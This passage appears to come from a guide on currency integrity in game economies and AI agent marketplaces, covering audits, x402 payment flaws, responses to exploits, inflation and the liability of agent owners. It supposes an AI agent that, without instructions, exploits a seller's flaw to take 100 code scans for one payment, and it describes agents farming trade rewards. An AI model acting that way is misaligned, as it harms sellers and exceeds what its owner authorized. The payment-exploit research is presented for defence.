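The faster the damage can spread, the more often the audit should run. A monthly audit that also compared materials used with goods made could have exposed EVE's exploit years earlier. In Kingdom of Loathing, prices soared within hours, so even a daily audit might have been too late. The audit should continue after a bug is patched. In October 2007 Jick patched a different currency bug in Kingdom of Loathing, and in December exploiters found a way around the patch.

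The equation does not detect credits or goods that the system issued by mistake but logged correctly. If EVE's software had logged each free batch as ordinary production, the totals would have matched. A second check compares what the system issued with what should have caused it. If a recipe needs one unit of ore for each plate, and the logs show 10,000 plates but only 9,000 units of ore used, 1,000 plates were made without ore. In the marketplace example, if the 50,000 new credits were sign-up bonuses of 10 each, there should be 5,000 new customers who qualified for one.

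### Payments and deliveries in agent marketplaces

A blockchain enforces similar rules for its own tokens. It rejects a transfer larger than the sender's balance, and the token's code accepts each standard x402 payment authorization on Base only once. But a marketplace and its sellers keep other records that the blockchain does not protect.

| Record | Who usually keeps it | What the operator should check |
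|---|---|---|
| Dollar tokens | The blockchain | The marketplace's own wallet agrees with its accounts |
| Marketplace credits | The marketplace | Opening stock plus issued minus destroyed equals the sum of balances |
| Licences | The marketplace or the seller | Opening number plus sold minus expired or revoked equals the number in force, and no serial number appears twice |
| Deliveries | The seller | Each delivery has one settled payment for that item, and each payment has one delivery or refund |

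Research on x402 has found many failures to match payments with deliveries. A seller's server typically asks a facilitator whether a payment is valid, does the work, and then asks the facilitator to move the money. Until the money moves, the blockchain has no record that the authorization was used, so several requests carrying the same authorization can pass the check, just as two withdrawals can both read a balance of 100.

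Li and colleagues measured the effect on a public service that used a test network. In the worst round, one payment of a tenth of a cent settled once but triggered 248 deliveries. In their own test system, the duplicates stopped when the server recorded the payment's identity before releasing anything.

Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, ran a similar test with real money, using Coinbase's facilitator and their own shop. They got two deliveries for one payment in three of 50 rounds (6%). The two studies' rates are hard to compare because Li and colleagues sent 1,000 requests at once and Ling and colleagues sent 20. In both tests only one payment went through, so a seller would not have found the loss by checking the blockchain alone.

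The closest counterpart to the two withdrawals involves services whose price isn't known in advance, such as AI models that charge by the length of the answer. The buyer authorizes a maximum, and the seller collects the actual cost afterwards. Ling and colleagues sent 50 simultaneous requests to one such service with an allowance of one cent. The service checked each request against the full allowance and answered all 50. The answers were worth 4.7 cents, but the service collected payment for only four of them, about a tenth of a cent in total. Ling and colleagues attribute the 46 failed collections to the allowance running out, but the four payments used only about a tenth of it, so something else may have contributed. A seller can avoid the problem by reserving the maximum price of each request before starting work, as a hotel does with a deposit on a card.

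A genuine payment can also be used to obtain an item it wasn't meant for. In x402's standard scheme, the buyer's signature covers the amount, the recipient and the expiry time, but not the item. Ling and colleagues used a payment for one item to obtain another at the same price, and it worked in all 100 trials. In Coinbase's catalogue, 38% of the sites offered several items at the same price. The seller still receives the right amount, so swapping one weather report for another does little harm, but a swap matters more if the second item is sold out or restricted to certain buyers. Ling and colleagues propose that the buyer's signature also cover the full request.

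Goods can also leak after a proper sale. Many websites let intermediate servers keep copies of pages so that the pages load faster. In a test by Li and colleagues, a common type of intermediate server gave its copy of paid content to all 1,000 visitors who had not paid. When the seller's server marked the content as not to be stored, none of those visitors got it.

These weaknesses are widespread. Wang and colleagues tested 15 facilitators, which handled 99% of the x402 transactions in their data, and found that each broke at least one of eight security rules. They confirmed that buyers could get service without paying through two facilitators and saw a high risk of it with ten more, where the outcome depended on the seller's software. For ethical reasons, they did not try this on real merchants. The facilitators have since acknowledged the problems and adopted mitigations, so the results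 describe x402 before those changes.

Wang and colleagues recommend that a seller release the goods only after settlement succeeds, and undo any work if settlement fails. Undoing work takes extra programming, because none of the seller software kits they examined could do it automatically. Releasing goods only after settlement shifts some risk to the buyer, who may pay and receive nothing. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) points out that none of x402's three payment schemes includes a hold that lapses if the seller fails to deliver. To give a refund, a seller has to send a separate payment.

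Other payment systems have similar gaps. In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built mathematical models of x402, Google's AP2 and two other protocols, and used a proof program to search for sequences of valid steps that produce a wrong result. They found 40 previously undocumented cases, and 46 that were already known or used to calibrate the method. The models follow specifications and published code, so a finding does not prove that any particular service is vulnerable. The researchers confirmed ten of the cases with working code or more detailed traces.

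x402's documentation offers two optional extensions that would help an operator. One attaches an identifier to each payment so that a buyer can retry safely, and the other has the seller sign a receipt for each successful response. An operator could require both from every seller in the catalogue and compare the receipts with settlements on the blockchain. In the case that Li and colleagues measured, that comparison would have turned up 248 receipts for one payment.

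## Responding after an exploit has been used

By the time an audit turns up missing money, whoever used the flaw already has the gains and may be spending them. The operator first decides whether to stop trade, then fixes the flaw and measures the damage. It can then deal with the surplus in four ways: restore an earlier copy of the records, trace the gains and remove them, drain the surplus gradually, or accept it. Delay leaves fewer options, because each further trade passes some of the gains to people who did nothing wrong.

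### Stopping trade

Blizzard's action game Diablo III had auction houses where players sold items and gold, including one that used real money. On 7 May 2013, Blizzard released an update in the Americas that raised the unit in which players sold gold from 1 million to 10 million. The change exposed an overflow error. In an example from IBTimes UK's *Glitch Nets Diablo III Players Trillions in Digital Gold*, a player listed 6 billion gold, but the game deducted only 1.7 billion. When the player cancelled the auction, the game returned the full 6 billion, creating 4.3 billion in new gold. That difference matches the 32-bit limit of about 4.29 billion, so the deducted amount had probably wrapped around. According to a forum post, one player accumulated 371 trillion gold.

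After players reported a duplication bug in Diablo 3, Blizzard took the auction houses in the Americas offline and suspended gold trades. It released a fix the same day but kept trade closed until staff had audited every transaction from the period, according to an account by production director John Hight reproduced in PureDiablo's *Blizzard’s Official Statement on Diablo 3 Auction House Duping*. Tom's Hardware's *Diablo 3 Auction Houses Down At Least Another 24 Hours* reports that staff let Tuesday's auctions expire and were still reviewing transactions on Thursday morning.

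A trading freeze keeps the gains in place while staff investigate, but it also stops honest users from trading. It can also create a new flaw, as it did in Amazon's online role-playing game New World. Around the start of November 2021, Amazon responded to a duplication bug by disabling every transfer of wealth between players, including market purchases and payments to companies, the player groups that own towns. Within hours, players found a way to profit from the freeze. According to TechRaptor, a company could order a town upgrade that never started, and the game refunded its cost after a player logged out and back in. Presumably the freeze had blocked the charge but not the refund.

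Amazon fixed both bugs and reopened trade within days, then suspended it again when players duplicated housing items. GameSpot's *Amazon Has Banned More Than 1,200 New World Cheaters Following Economy Shutdowns* (2021) reports that trade resumed on 16 November. Luxendra, a community manager at Amazon, apologized for the first freeze and promised to compensate companies that had fallen behind on town taxes because of it.

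SlashGear's *Amazon's New World Just Had A Dire 24 Hours* argues that Amazon should have taken the whole game offline. That would have prevented the refund trick, but it would also have stopped people who only wanted to explore. A full closure makes sense when the gains from an exploit are spreading quickly and a fix is hours away. A partial freeze is better for a longer investigation, provided the operator has already tried it on a test server and checked what happens to half-finished orders, refunds and upgrades.

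### Fixing the flaw and measuring the damage

A fix should cover every function with the same weakness. In New World, exploiters altered the messages their computers sent to the server to copy coins and items in trades, and a similar attack was later used to copy housing items. After the gold bug, Blizzard audited its code for similar errors.

The supply audit gives the size of the surplus, but the operator also needs to know which accounts created it, who received it and how much has left the marketplace. Blizzard could reconstruct this from records of auctions and gold trades, but Ultima Online's developers had to collect new evidence. Tim Cotten, one of the developers, added a hidden mark to the game's rarest items so the team could recognize copies. According to PC Gamer, they let the code run for a few weeks before acting. By keeping the mark secret, they learned how the duplicators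 made copies and where they stored them, but more innocent players could buy copies in the meantime.

### Restoring, removing, draining or accepting

Restoring an earlier copy of the records removes every duplicate, including those that nobody has found, but it also erases all honest work and trade since the copy was made. That loss may be small within an hour of an exploit. EVE Online's starbase bug lasted four years, so restoring a copy from before it began would have deleted most of the game's history.

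Within days, Blizzard considered restoring Diablo III to its state before the update and decided against it. Hight said that a restoration would have required a long shutdown and erased every player's progress since the update, although only 415 players had exploited the bug for gain. It also would not have returned the real money that players had paid each other. Blizzard instead locked suspicious accounts, including those of collaborators who held gold or items for the exploiters, and then banned each one or restored it to an earlier state. Uninvolved players kept their purchases and earnings. By the time of Hight's statement, Blizzard had recovered more than 85% of the excess gold from the accounts involved. It gave the proceeds of the exploiters' auctions, and its own fees on them, to a children's hospital charity.

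Some prices fell quickly. The radiant star amethyst, a gem, averaged 41.2 million gold in the first six days of May, 85.8 million on 7 and 8 May, and about 26.1 million on 15 May, according to the Mises Institute, an American free-market think tank. But a type of ruby rose from 337,000 gold during the exploit to 375,000 a week later. Gold had been losing value for months, and Blizzard also reversed the change in stack size, so prices alone cannot show how well the removal worked.

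Amazon removed duplicates from New World in two passes. According to its statement, reproduced in full in Vulkk's *New World banned 1200 players for using the Dupe Exploit* (2021), bans on 2 November eliminated over 80% of the duplicated value. By 15 November, after 460 more bans, Amazon had removed 98% of what remained. If both percentages refer to the same stock, at most about 0.4% was left. Amazon let accidental recipients keep the remainder. Both figures cover only duplicates Amazon had identified. In the two weeks between the passes, the remaining copies continued to hurt players competing for the best equipment. PC Gamer's *New World permabans over 1200 accounts for duping exploits* adds that videos and forum posts about the exploits had circulated before Amazon acted.

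Removing the proceeds of an exploit can also affect honest users, so the operator needs a way to correct mistakes. In an Ultima Online crackdown that eliminated 15 trillion gold, the developers also withdrew cheques for more than a million gold, which some players had written for legitimate reasons. According to WCNews' *'Dirty Money' Erased From Ultima Online*, the game automatically replaced most of those cheques with smaller ones and put the difficult cases in sealed containers for staff to handle.

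If the gains have spread too far to trace, the operator can remove them by raising fees. With an extra fee of 1%, removing a surplus of 500,000 credits would take 50 million credits of trade, and honest traders would pay most of the fees. The developers of Kingdom of Loathing partly avoided charging honest players by selling expensive, useless trophies to the exploiters. This wouldn't work on an agent sent to buy code scans, because it has no use for a trophy.

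Accepting the surplus is reasonable when it is small or when tracing it would cost more than it recovers. Accepting it is harder if customers can exchange credits for dollars. Suppose a marketplace holds $100,000 to back 100,000 credits, and an exploit creates 5,000 more. The operator has to add $5,000, or the last customers to cash out will not be paid.

### Tracing mixed balances

Suppose an account holds 9,000 honest and 1,000 counterfeit credits and pays 2,000 to a seller. The credits are interchangeable, so the operator needs a rule for deciding how many of the 2,000 to treat as counterfeit. *Tendrils of Crime* (Ahmed-Rengers, Shumailov and Anderson, 2019) compares three such rules for stolen bitcoins. The "haircut" rule applies the account's overall proportion to each payment, so 200 of the 2,000 credits count as counterfeit. The "poison" rule counts everything that leaves the account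 as counterfeit. A third rule, which a London judge laid down in 1816 for disputed funds, assumes that money leaves an account in the order it arrived.

| Rule | Taken from the seller | Taken from the payer | Total removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haircut | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Poison, applied to the payment only | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Poison, applied to the remaining balance too | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
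| First in, first out, if the counterfeits arrived first | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| First in, first out, if the counterfeits arrived last | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Under the haircut rule, the seller loses a tenth of the price. If all 2,000 credits are treated as counterfeit, the seller loses the whole price of something already delivered, and at least 1,000 honest credits are destroyed. Neither rule is necessary if the payer is the duplicator and still has 8,000 credits, because the operator can take 1,000 credits from the payer and nothing from the seller. The operator needs one of the rules once the duplicator's account is empty or if the payer is also innocent.

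Delay makes the haircut rule less practical. If the seller already had 18,000 honest credits, the 200 counterfeits are 1% of the balance, and the seller's next payment of 1,000 passes on ten of them. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues applied the haircut and poison rules to major bitcoin thefts from 2014 and found that, by 2017, more than 90% of active wallets held some tainted money. They liken compensating victims this way to taxing every user. They prefer the first-in-first-out rule because it spreads the taint less widely, although the table shows that the seller's loss then depends on chance timing.

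### Separating abusers from innocent recipients

Ultima Online's management rejected Cotten's plan to delete all the marked copies. Customer service staff agreed with management, because many players had bought copies with honestly earned gold, and hundreds or thousands on each server might have quit. The staff also asked how many copies a player should have to own before being banned. That number is a poor test of guilt, because a player who only bought from the duplicators could also own many copies.

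The developers instead targeted the players who ran the trade. These players had houses full of copies, sold them through computer-run vendors, and sold the gold for cash. The team banned them just before the servers came back from maintenance, so they could not log in to rescue their goods. Cotten and a colleague then used a script to delete dozens of houses and everything in them, leaving burning rubble and an effigy of a traitor at each. Players raced to claim the vacant plots, some in prime locations. Senior management, which had barely tolerated such a public punishment, told the team not to do it again. Customer service dealt with later cases at its own discretion.

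Other operators based penalties on how often someone used a flaw. In Guild Wars 2, a typing error cut the price of some weapons by a factor of 1,000. The developers banned players who had exploited it hundreds of times and suspended those who had done so dozens of times, according to the Guild Wars 2 Wiki. Banned players could return if they apologized and promised to delete what they had gained, but the developers banned some again for trying to launder those gains.

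Embark Studios considered more than the count. Its game ARC Raiders, a shooter in which players carry loot out of dangerous areas, had exploits that arose from what the studio admitted was its own design flaw. In ARC Raiders' *An Update on Recent Exploits and Corrective Actions* (2026), published on 17 February, Embark explained that it had delayed enforcement to check reports against data and to separate accidents from repeated, intentional abuse. It then chose penalties by severity, intent, frequency and impact:

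- warnings for limited abuse
- removal of coins linked to the exploits
- suspensions for severe cases, especially those that harmed the economy or other players

In June, Embark announced strict measures against people involved in duplicating items, along with new safeguards. ARC Raiders' *Live Update 1.33.0* (2026) introduced automatic compensation for players who had lost loot to a cheater. Such a scheme must remove the cheater's copy, or the compensation duplicates the loot. Neither announcement included totals for penalties or recovered goods, so Embark's results are hard to compare with Blizzard's or Amazon's.

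Amazon separated recovering the gains from punishing people. It took duplicated coins even from companies that had triggered the town-upgrade bug by accident, but reserved further measures for egregious cases. An operator of an agent marketplace could do the same, and has more reason to, because repetition is weaker evidence of intent for an agent's owner than for a player. A program can repeat a profitable request a thousand times before its owner looks at the log. An instruction to look for flaws would be better evidence, as would the owner moving the gains elsewhere after learning of them.

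### Whether the agent's owner is liable

Suppose an owner tells an agent to buy a hundred code scans as cheaply as possible. The agent takes all hundred for the price of one after finding that a seller's server accepts one payment for many scans. The owner, who never mentioned exploits, learns about this one a week later.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that under the law of agency, an agent's acts bind the principal, the person the agent acts for, if they fall within the agent's actual or apparent authority. Actual authority comes from what the principal has indicated the agent should do. Apparent authority can arise when the principal's conduct leads a third party to believe that the agent has permission. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of an agent who has to send a parcel overnight. The agent may choose the courier unless told which to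 use, but may not spend $150 on a $100 budget.

An instruction to buy "as cheaply as possible" leaves the choice of seller open and does not mention flaws. The owner can argue that it gave no permission to take scans without paying. The seller can reply that the owner gave the agent a wallet and sent it to market. *Operational Agency* (2026) uses a similar case, in which a lawful request for a report on market trends leads an AI to deploy other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. It describes a "responsibility gap" in which the software's independence hides the human choices behind the act, while the software has no legal personhood and cannot bear responsibility. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) starts from the view that automated technology is a proxy for human intent, which suggests that people are responsible unless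 the technology was faulty.

There is no general answer yet on how far owners are responsible when their agents use an exploit. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability but announced its withdrawal in February 2025. An ordinary instruction is weak evidence that the owner meant to cheat, so it is a poor basis for a ban, but the owner still should not keep 99 unpaid scans. A marketplace's terms can require owners to return or pay for anything their agents gain through a flaw, whatever the agents' instructions were. Whether the owner must also compensate others for further damage may depend on the country and on how carefully the owner supervised the agent.

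### Arranging recovery in advance

The remedies used in games work on credits in the operator's own database, but usually not on settled stablecoin payments. Restoring an old copy of the database can duplicate money, because it undoes a withdrawal in the marketplace's records but not on the blockchain.

Operators who can halt an entire blockchain may still act too late to prevent all losses. An attacker borrowed more than $75 million against nearly worthless collateral on the Cronos blockchain. Its operators stopped the chain for almost 24 hours and restored it to an earlier state, but about $6 million had already moved to another blockchain, White reports in *Crypto.com-affiliated Cronos blockchain halted after Tectonic theft*. Critics objected to stopping everyone for a flaw in one application. After another attack, the operators of the Cosmos Hub blockchain paused it and moved the attacker's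 tokens to a wallet their companies controlled, but $1.8 million was already out of reach, White reports in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*.

A marketplace that takes stablecoins therefore has to arrange for recovery before anything goes wrong. Delaying sellers' withdrawals is the closest substitute for a game's control of its ledger. If earnings are held for 24 hours, staff can cancel payouts from any exploit they detect in that time. New World used a similar delay against coin sellers, making new accounts wait 72 hours before they could transfer money. The delay burdens honest sellers, who have their own bills to pay. It also requires the marketplace or an escrow service to hold the money, which x402 does not do. Holding a day's earnings as one sum would avoid the cost of a separate escrow for each one-cent sale.

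A spending limit lets a smaller deposit cover the losses from an exploit. Suppose a flaw lets an owner collect false refunds, and staff need up to three hours to notice. If the marketplace's wallet pays each owner at most $20 an hour, the owner can take about $60, which a $60 deposit would cover. But many small customers would refuse to deposit that much, since it would buy 6,000 services at the median x402 price of one cent. With a limit of $1 an hour, a $3 deposit is enough. The limit has to apply to each owner rather than each account, because otherwise someone with a hundred accounts could take a hundred times as much. *The Agent Economy* (2026) suggests making an agent's creator or operator liable at first, then relying more on insurance and deposits as the market matures.

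A freeze also stops less activity than it would in a game. The marketplace can close its catalogue and stop paying out credits, but a buyer's agent that has saved a seller's address can keep paying that seller directly.

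## Managing a currency the marketplace issues

A game's currency can lose value even if nobody duplicates coins, because players create money by playing. Computer-run shopkeepers, for example, buy players' items with newly created gold. According to *Synthetic Worlds*, a Minneapolis Fed review of a book by Castronova, computer-run characters were the main source of new money in EverQuest. The amount created therefore rises with the number of players and the hours they play.

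Sinks don't rise in the same way, because they depend on purchases that players can put off or avoid. A player who has a house and good armour may earn gold for months and spend hardly any of it. How a charge is calculated also matters. Ultima Online's computer-run vendors at first charged rent according to the materials in the goods they held. Simpson describes players pricing their goods absurdly high so that nobody would buy them, and using the vendors as cheap, theft-proof storage. The designers then based the rent on the asking price, and the practice became much less common.

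### The daily balance

For any period:

change in stock = credits created − credits destroyed

Suppose a marketplace gives each of its 10,000 agents 20 credits a day. It also takes a 5% fee on 2 million credits of daily trade and deletes the credits it collects.

- Created: 10,000 × 20 = 200,000
- Destroyed: 5% × 2,000,000 = 100,000
- Change: 100,000 more credits each day

At that rate, a stock of 5 million credits doubles in 50 days. If the marketplace spent its fee income instead of deleting it, the stock would grow twice as fast, since those credits would go back into circulation.

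A 10% fee would destroy 200,000 credits a day and stop the growth if trade stayed at 2 million, but trade would probably fall. A seller who does a job for 100 credits at a cost of 92 makes 3 credits after a 5% fee but loses 2 after a 10% fee. Some sellers will raise their prices, some will stop, and others will arrange with their customers to settle in dollar tokens elsewhere. If trade falls to 1.5 million, the stock still grows by 50,000 a day. If trade halves, the marketplace loses half its business and the 10% fee destroys only as many credits as the 5% fee did.

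Cutting the daily grant from 20 credits to 10 would also balance the sum without directly penalizing trade. But agents that relied on the grant would have less to spend, so trade might shrink in that case too.

The 50-day estimate assumes that daily trade stays at 2 million credits however many exist. If the extra credits push prices up, the same jobs cost more and the fee takes more credits. If daily trade stays at 40% of the stock, as it is at the start, the fee destroys 2% of the stock each day. The stock would be about 8.2 million after 50 days and would stop growing at 10 million, where that 2% equals the 200,000 credits created each day. A percentage fee therefore limits inflation to some extent by itself. A flat charge of 10 credits a month does not, because it removes the same number of credits however high prices go.

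### When a growing stock raises prices

Economists relate money to prices with the equation of exchange:

MV = PQ

M is the stock of money, V its velocity (how often the average credit changes hands in a given period), P the price level and Q the quantity of goods sold. In the example, M is 5 million and V is 0.4 a day, which gives the 2 million of daily trade. If M doubles while V and Q stay the same, prices double.

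Prices need not rise if Q grows as fast as M. A marketplace with 10% more credits and 10% more code scans for sale can keep the same price per scan. Prices may also hold steady if V falls because owners leave their credits idle, but this is less reassuring because they can start spending them at any time.

The best-known measurements come from EverQuest II. Sony gave Castronova, the communication researcher Dmitri Williams and their colleagues records of 314 million transactions, and they published the results in 2009. USC Annenberg's *How would a massive multiplayer game respond to an economic collapse?*, a summary from Williams's university, reports that inflation on one server "rose more than 50 percent in five months". This probably means that prices rose by that much, or about 165% at an annual rate. The summary attributes the rise to an influx of money and changes in population. *Macroeconomic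 Conceptualization in EVE Online* (Rempel, 2020) describes the study as finding that prices moved in the same direction as the money supply, while a larger population lowered them. New players can lower prices because they bring more goods to market and need some cash of their own.

Rempel, then an undergraduate, found a different pattern in EVE Online between 2012 and March 2020. A 1% increase in the money supply was associated with about 1.25% more output, valued at current prices, and 0.19% lower prices. Rempel's explanation is that the developers kept releasing expansions that let players produce more. This is a correlation, so it does not establish that adding money lowered prices, but it does show that an operator cannot predict prices from the money supply alone.

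### Habitat's pawn machines

In Habitat, a graphical virtual world from 1985, each new player received 2,000 tokens, plus 100 more each day they logged in. Vending machines created goods from nothing and sold them, while pawn machines bought goods back with newly created tokens. The developers let vending machine prices vary by location and mistakenly set two of them below what the pawn machines paid.

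| Item | Vending machine price | Pawn machine price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doll | 75 | 100 | 25 |
| Crystal ball | 18,000 | 30,000 | 12,000 |

*The Lessons of Lucasfilm's Habitat*, written by the game's developers, describes how a few players spent hours one night carrying dolls across town to sell until they could afford a crystal ball. A player who started with 2,000 tokens and could carry as many dolls as they could afford would have needed eight trips. Each crystal ball then earned as much profit as 480 dolls.

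*Recovering a Lost Document* (Farmer, 2026), which reproduces the developer's own account from 1988, reports that at least three players finished with between 100,000 and 500,000 tokens each. The next morning, a daily status report showed that the money supply had grown fivefold. The test population was small, so a few people could increase the total that much. The developers corrected the prices, and the newly rich players spent their gains on treasure hunts for everyone else.

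A supply audit would have found nothing wrong, because the pawn machines had issued every token according to their rules. The developers noticed the problem only because they also tracked the total supply. An operator should therefore set an alarm for unusual growth in the supply, even when the accounts balance.

A marketplace can easily prevent this mistake by keeping its lowest selling price, after discounts, above its highest buyback price for anything it both sells and buys back. This rule should also cover goods that customers can convert into other goods. In Ultima Online, shops sold cloth and wood at subsidized prices and bought the finished products at a premium until the shops ran out of cash. An agent marketplace would make the same mistake if it sold 1,000 compute credits for $8 in a promotion and refunded unused credits at the normal price of $10. Habitat's players had to walk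 across town to exploit the price difference, but an agent could repeat the purchase and refund many times a minute.

### Ultima Online's closed stock

Ultima Online's designers tried to prevent inflation by fixing the quantity of material in the world. Each object contained units of basic resources drawn from a central pool. A sword might contain two units of metal, which returned to the pool when the sword broke. Monsters and their loot drew on the same pool.

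The design failed because players kept things. One player had more than 10,000 identical shirts in a house. As hoards grew, the resource pool emptied, and the game could no longer produce enough monsters and treasure. The designers added resources, but players hoarded those too. The designers considered taxes and maintenance fees to recover goods, but players strongly resisted rules that took things away from them. The designers eventually abandoned the loop, letting worn-out goods disappear and adding new resources at a roughly constant rate.

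Many of the hoarded goods existed only because the game rewarded production. A tailor gained skill from every shirt, whether or not anyone wanted it. Koster, one of the game's lead designers, describes gold getting stuck in a similar way in *The evolution of UO's economy*. Crafters spent their gold on practice materials from miners, and it then passed to hoarders, who had nothing to spend it on. The supply of gold was also fixed at that stage, so trade was short of money while large amounts sat idle.

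After the designers let the supply of gold float, the supply settled at a level where sinks removed gold as fast as faucets created it. Koster reports that the exchange rate held at 200 gold to the dollar from about three months after launch until well after he left the project. Then an expansion called Renaissance made gold much easier to collect, and gold eventually lost about 99% of its value.

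That collapse caused trouble because the game's rules contained many fixed amounts of gold, such as the price of a castle or the reward for killing a monster. Once gold lost value, the rewards seemed too small, but raising them created more gold and lowered its value again. An operator can avoid some of this by setting fees as percentages and keeping the remaining fixed amounts in one place where staff can review them together.

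Occasional sales were a poor substitute for regular sinks. Ultima Online's staff auctioned a special red hair dye to remove some of the gold left over from the early counterfeiting. Players queued for hours, and guards had to break up fights. The auction raised a lot of gold, but Simpson judged that it took too much staff time to be worthwhile.

### Unofficial money in Asheron's Call

Players may also choose a different currency for dealings among themselves. *Rubicite Breastplate Priced to Move, Cheap* (Burke, 2002) reports that players of Asheron's Call, a fantasy game of the same period, mostly bartered or paid each other in crystal shards and sturdy iron keys. The supply of official money was effectively unlimited and no player could find out how much there was, though the paper does not describe a moment when confidence in it collapsed. Shards and keys had the same two weaknesses, but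 players could at least forge the best armour from shards.

That use gave the designers more influence over the unofficial money than they may have realized. In one monthly update, they weakened the armour without warning. The change looked like an adjustment to combat, but it also made shards lose much of their value and made anyone who already owned the older, stronger armour suddenly richer.

The official money kept some value because players needed it to buy components for their spells. Marketplace credits will also keep some value if they pay for something agents need, such as the operator's own fees or computing time. If they don't, sellers can quote prices in dollar tokens, which are a much more convenient substitute than shards were. The operator would give sellers less reason to switch by publishing the total stock of credits and announcing changes to what they can buy.

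### Reading EVE Online's reports

EVE Online publishes monthly reports on its economy, with the underlying data. In January 2026, its faucets created 203.6 trillion ISK, according to The Nosy Gamer's *A Different Look At EVE Online's Monthly Economic Report For January 2026* (2026), a post on a player's blog. That was about 8% of the existing stock of about 2.5 quadrillion ISK. Yet EVE Online's *Monthly Economic Report* (2026) for January shows that ships cost about 20% less than a year earlier, and minerals about 50% less.

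Part of the explanation is that sinks destroyed some of the new money, and players who left took more out of circulation. EVE stops counting an account's ISK once the account has been inactive for 90 days, as The Nosy Gamer's *EVE Online's Monthly Economic Report For February 2026* (2026) explains. The balance for EVE therefore needs another term:

change in stock = faucets − sinks + net ISK from returning and departing accounts

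Over 2025 the last term was negative and removed 12.3% of the opening stock, though players who return bring their money back with them. In the final quarter, an expansion and seasonal events attracted enough players to make the term positive, and the total stock grew by 7.3%, according to The Nosy Gamer's *EVE Online's December 2025 Monthly Economic Report* (2026).

Mineral prices fell even during that quarter, so departures cannot be the whole explanation. The expansion had also changed mining, and players mined more, which raised Q in the equation. V was falling too, according to EVE Online's report for February.

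Prices also did not simply follow faucets over the next two months. According to EVE Online's report for March, faucets rose 17% that month while every price index fell. In April, faucets dropped back to about their February level, but mineral prices rose 9%. EVE Online's report for April also records two large battles, more destruction and less mining, so a shortage of minerals is a likelier cause of the April increase than a surplus of money.

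Monthly totals can also mislead because months differ in length. The Nosy Gamer found that players spent 7.6% less ISK in February than in January, but February was three days shorter, and spending per day rose by 2.3%.

An operator's figures may also conflict. In October 2025, EVE Online acknowledged that its chart of sinks and faucets disagreed with its money supply chart because the two used separate data. A month later, one chart showed the money supply falling by 4% while the data file showed it rising by 5.5% (The Nosy Gamer, 2025). The gap was about 235 trillion ISK, more than all the faucets created in January. An operator relying on the chart might have let faucets create more currency when the supply was already growing.

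### Credits in an agent marketplace

If code scans become more expensive in a marketplace that settles only in stablecoins, the increase comes from the market for scans or from the dollar itself. The balance between currency issued and currency removed matters once the operator gives agents something of its own to spend.

Sign-up credits create new currency each time an account opens. If agents can spend them only on the operator's own services, too many credits will strain the operator's budget before they affect anyone else's prices. If agents can also use the credits to pay each other, too many may raise other sellers' prices.

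A compute allowance gives an agent a right to processing time. When the operator fixes the price, excess allowances cause queues instead of inflation. Suppose the marketplace can supply 10,000 hours a day at 20 credits an hour and issues allowances totaling 200,000 credits a day, which is just enough to buy that supply. If agents save all their credits for ten days and then try to spend them at once, they will ask for 100,000 hours. To limit the queues, the operator can let the price rise at busy times or make unused allowances expire.

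Tomašev and colleagues propose a more ambitious use of credits, in which each user's agent would start with the same amount of a special currency and bid for shared resources, such as computing power, data or priority for urgent tasks. The aim is that no user would rather have what another user's agent obtained, including its leftover currency. They acknowledge that equal budgets would not make the agents equally good at bidding. They expect the system to release and refresh credits from time to time, but do not set a schedule.

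The expiry schedule affects both how equal budgets stay and how much agents can save. Suppose each agent receives 1,000 credits a week. If unspent credits never expire, an agent that has saved for a year can bid 52,000 against a newcomer's 1,000. If credits expire every week, budgets stay equal, but no agent can save for a request that matters more. Weekly expiry also wouldn't work for the proposal's own example, in which two assistants want the same holiday lodging and the one that gives way receives compensation to spend later. Gradual expiry could be a compromise. If balances shrink by 5% a week before each new grant, an agent with no other income can never save more than 20,000.

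### Rewards for trading

To attract business, a marketplace may pay a reward for each completed trade. An owner with two agents can then have them trade with each other. The price only moves between the owner's own wallets, so:

profit per trade = reward − fees

Suppose a marketplace pays a reward of 1 credit per sale and charges a 5% fee. An owner whose agents sell to each other at 2 credits pays 0.1 credits in fees and gains 0.9 credits per sale. A thousand such sales a day earn the owner 900 credits without providing anyone a useful service. The marketplace's trade figures look healthy while its stock of credits grows.

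A reward that is smaller than the fee removes this profit. If the marketplace charges 5% of the price and pays back 3%, an owner loses 2% on every trade between their own agents. But this has the same effect as a 2% fee, so the operator might as well lower the fee. The protection fails if the reward is a token whose price can change, since a reward worth 3% of the sale in the morning may be worth 8% by evening.

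Ultima Online had a similar problem when its shops began to buy shirts that nobody needed. Under the original rules, a shop with too many shirts stopped buying them, and players complained that they could not profit from their work. The designers gave in and let shops pay with newly created gold. To stop players from running scripts that made and sold shirts endlessly, they limited each shop to about ten purchases an hour. Simpson considered the resulting inflation minimal compared with that from counterfeiting. An agent marketplace would have to apply such a limit to each owner rather than each account.

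A similar case with AI agents occurred in SpaceMolt in 2026, when the Kurarin fleet's owner staged fights between accounts. The cases are similar because the game rewarded an event that one owner could arrange alone.

Evidence from real payments is less direct because the blockchain does not record why someone paid. Ling, Zhou and colleagues found x402 payments circulating among linked wallets. Reward farming could explain some of these payments, but so could testing or an owner moving money between accounts.

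An operator can learn more from its own marketplace by stopping the reward for a random half of owners for a few weeks and comparing their trade with that of the other half. It should select owners rather than accounts, because someone with accounts in both halves could move trades to the accounts that still earn the reward.

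## Deciding how the marketplace connects to real money

An operator that issues credits has to decide whether customers can exchange them for ordinary money. It can forbid the exchange, run one controlled channel for it, or let anyone buy and sell credits, and game companies have tried all three.

| Choice | What it protects | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid exchange | Rewards that people earn by taking part | Policing, and restrictions on honest gifts and uneven deals | The trade moves to outside sites |
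| One controlled channel | Buyers, who get a safe source of currency | Some participants buy an advantage, and the operator has a second market to watch | Outside sellers undercut the official price |
| Free exchange | Sellers, who can spend their earnings anywhere | Checks for fraud and laundering | Stolen money comes in, and a change of rules can wipe out real savings |

### Gold farming

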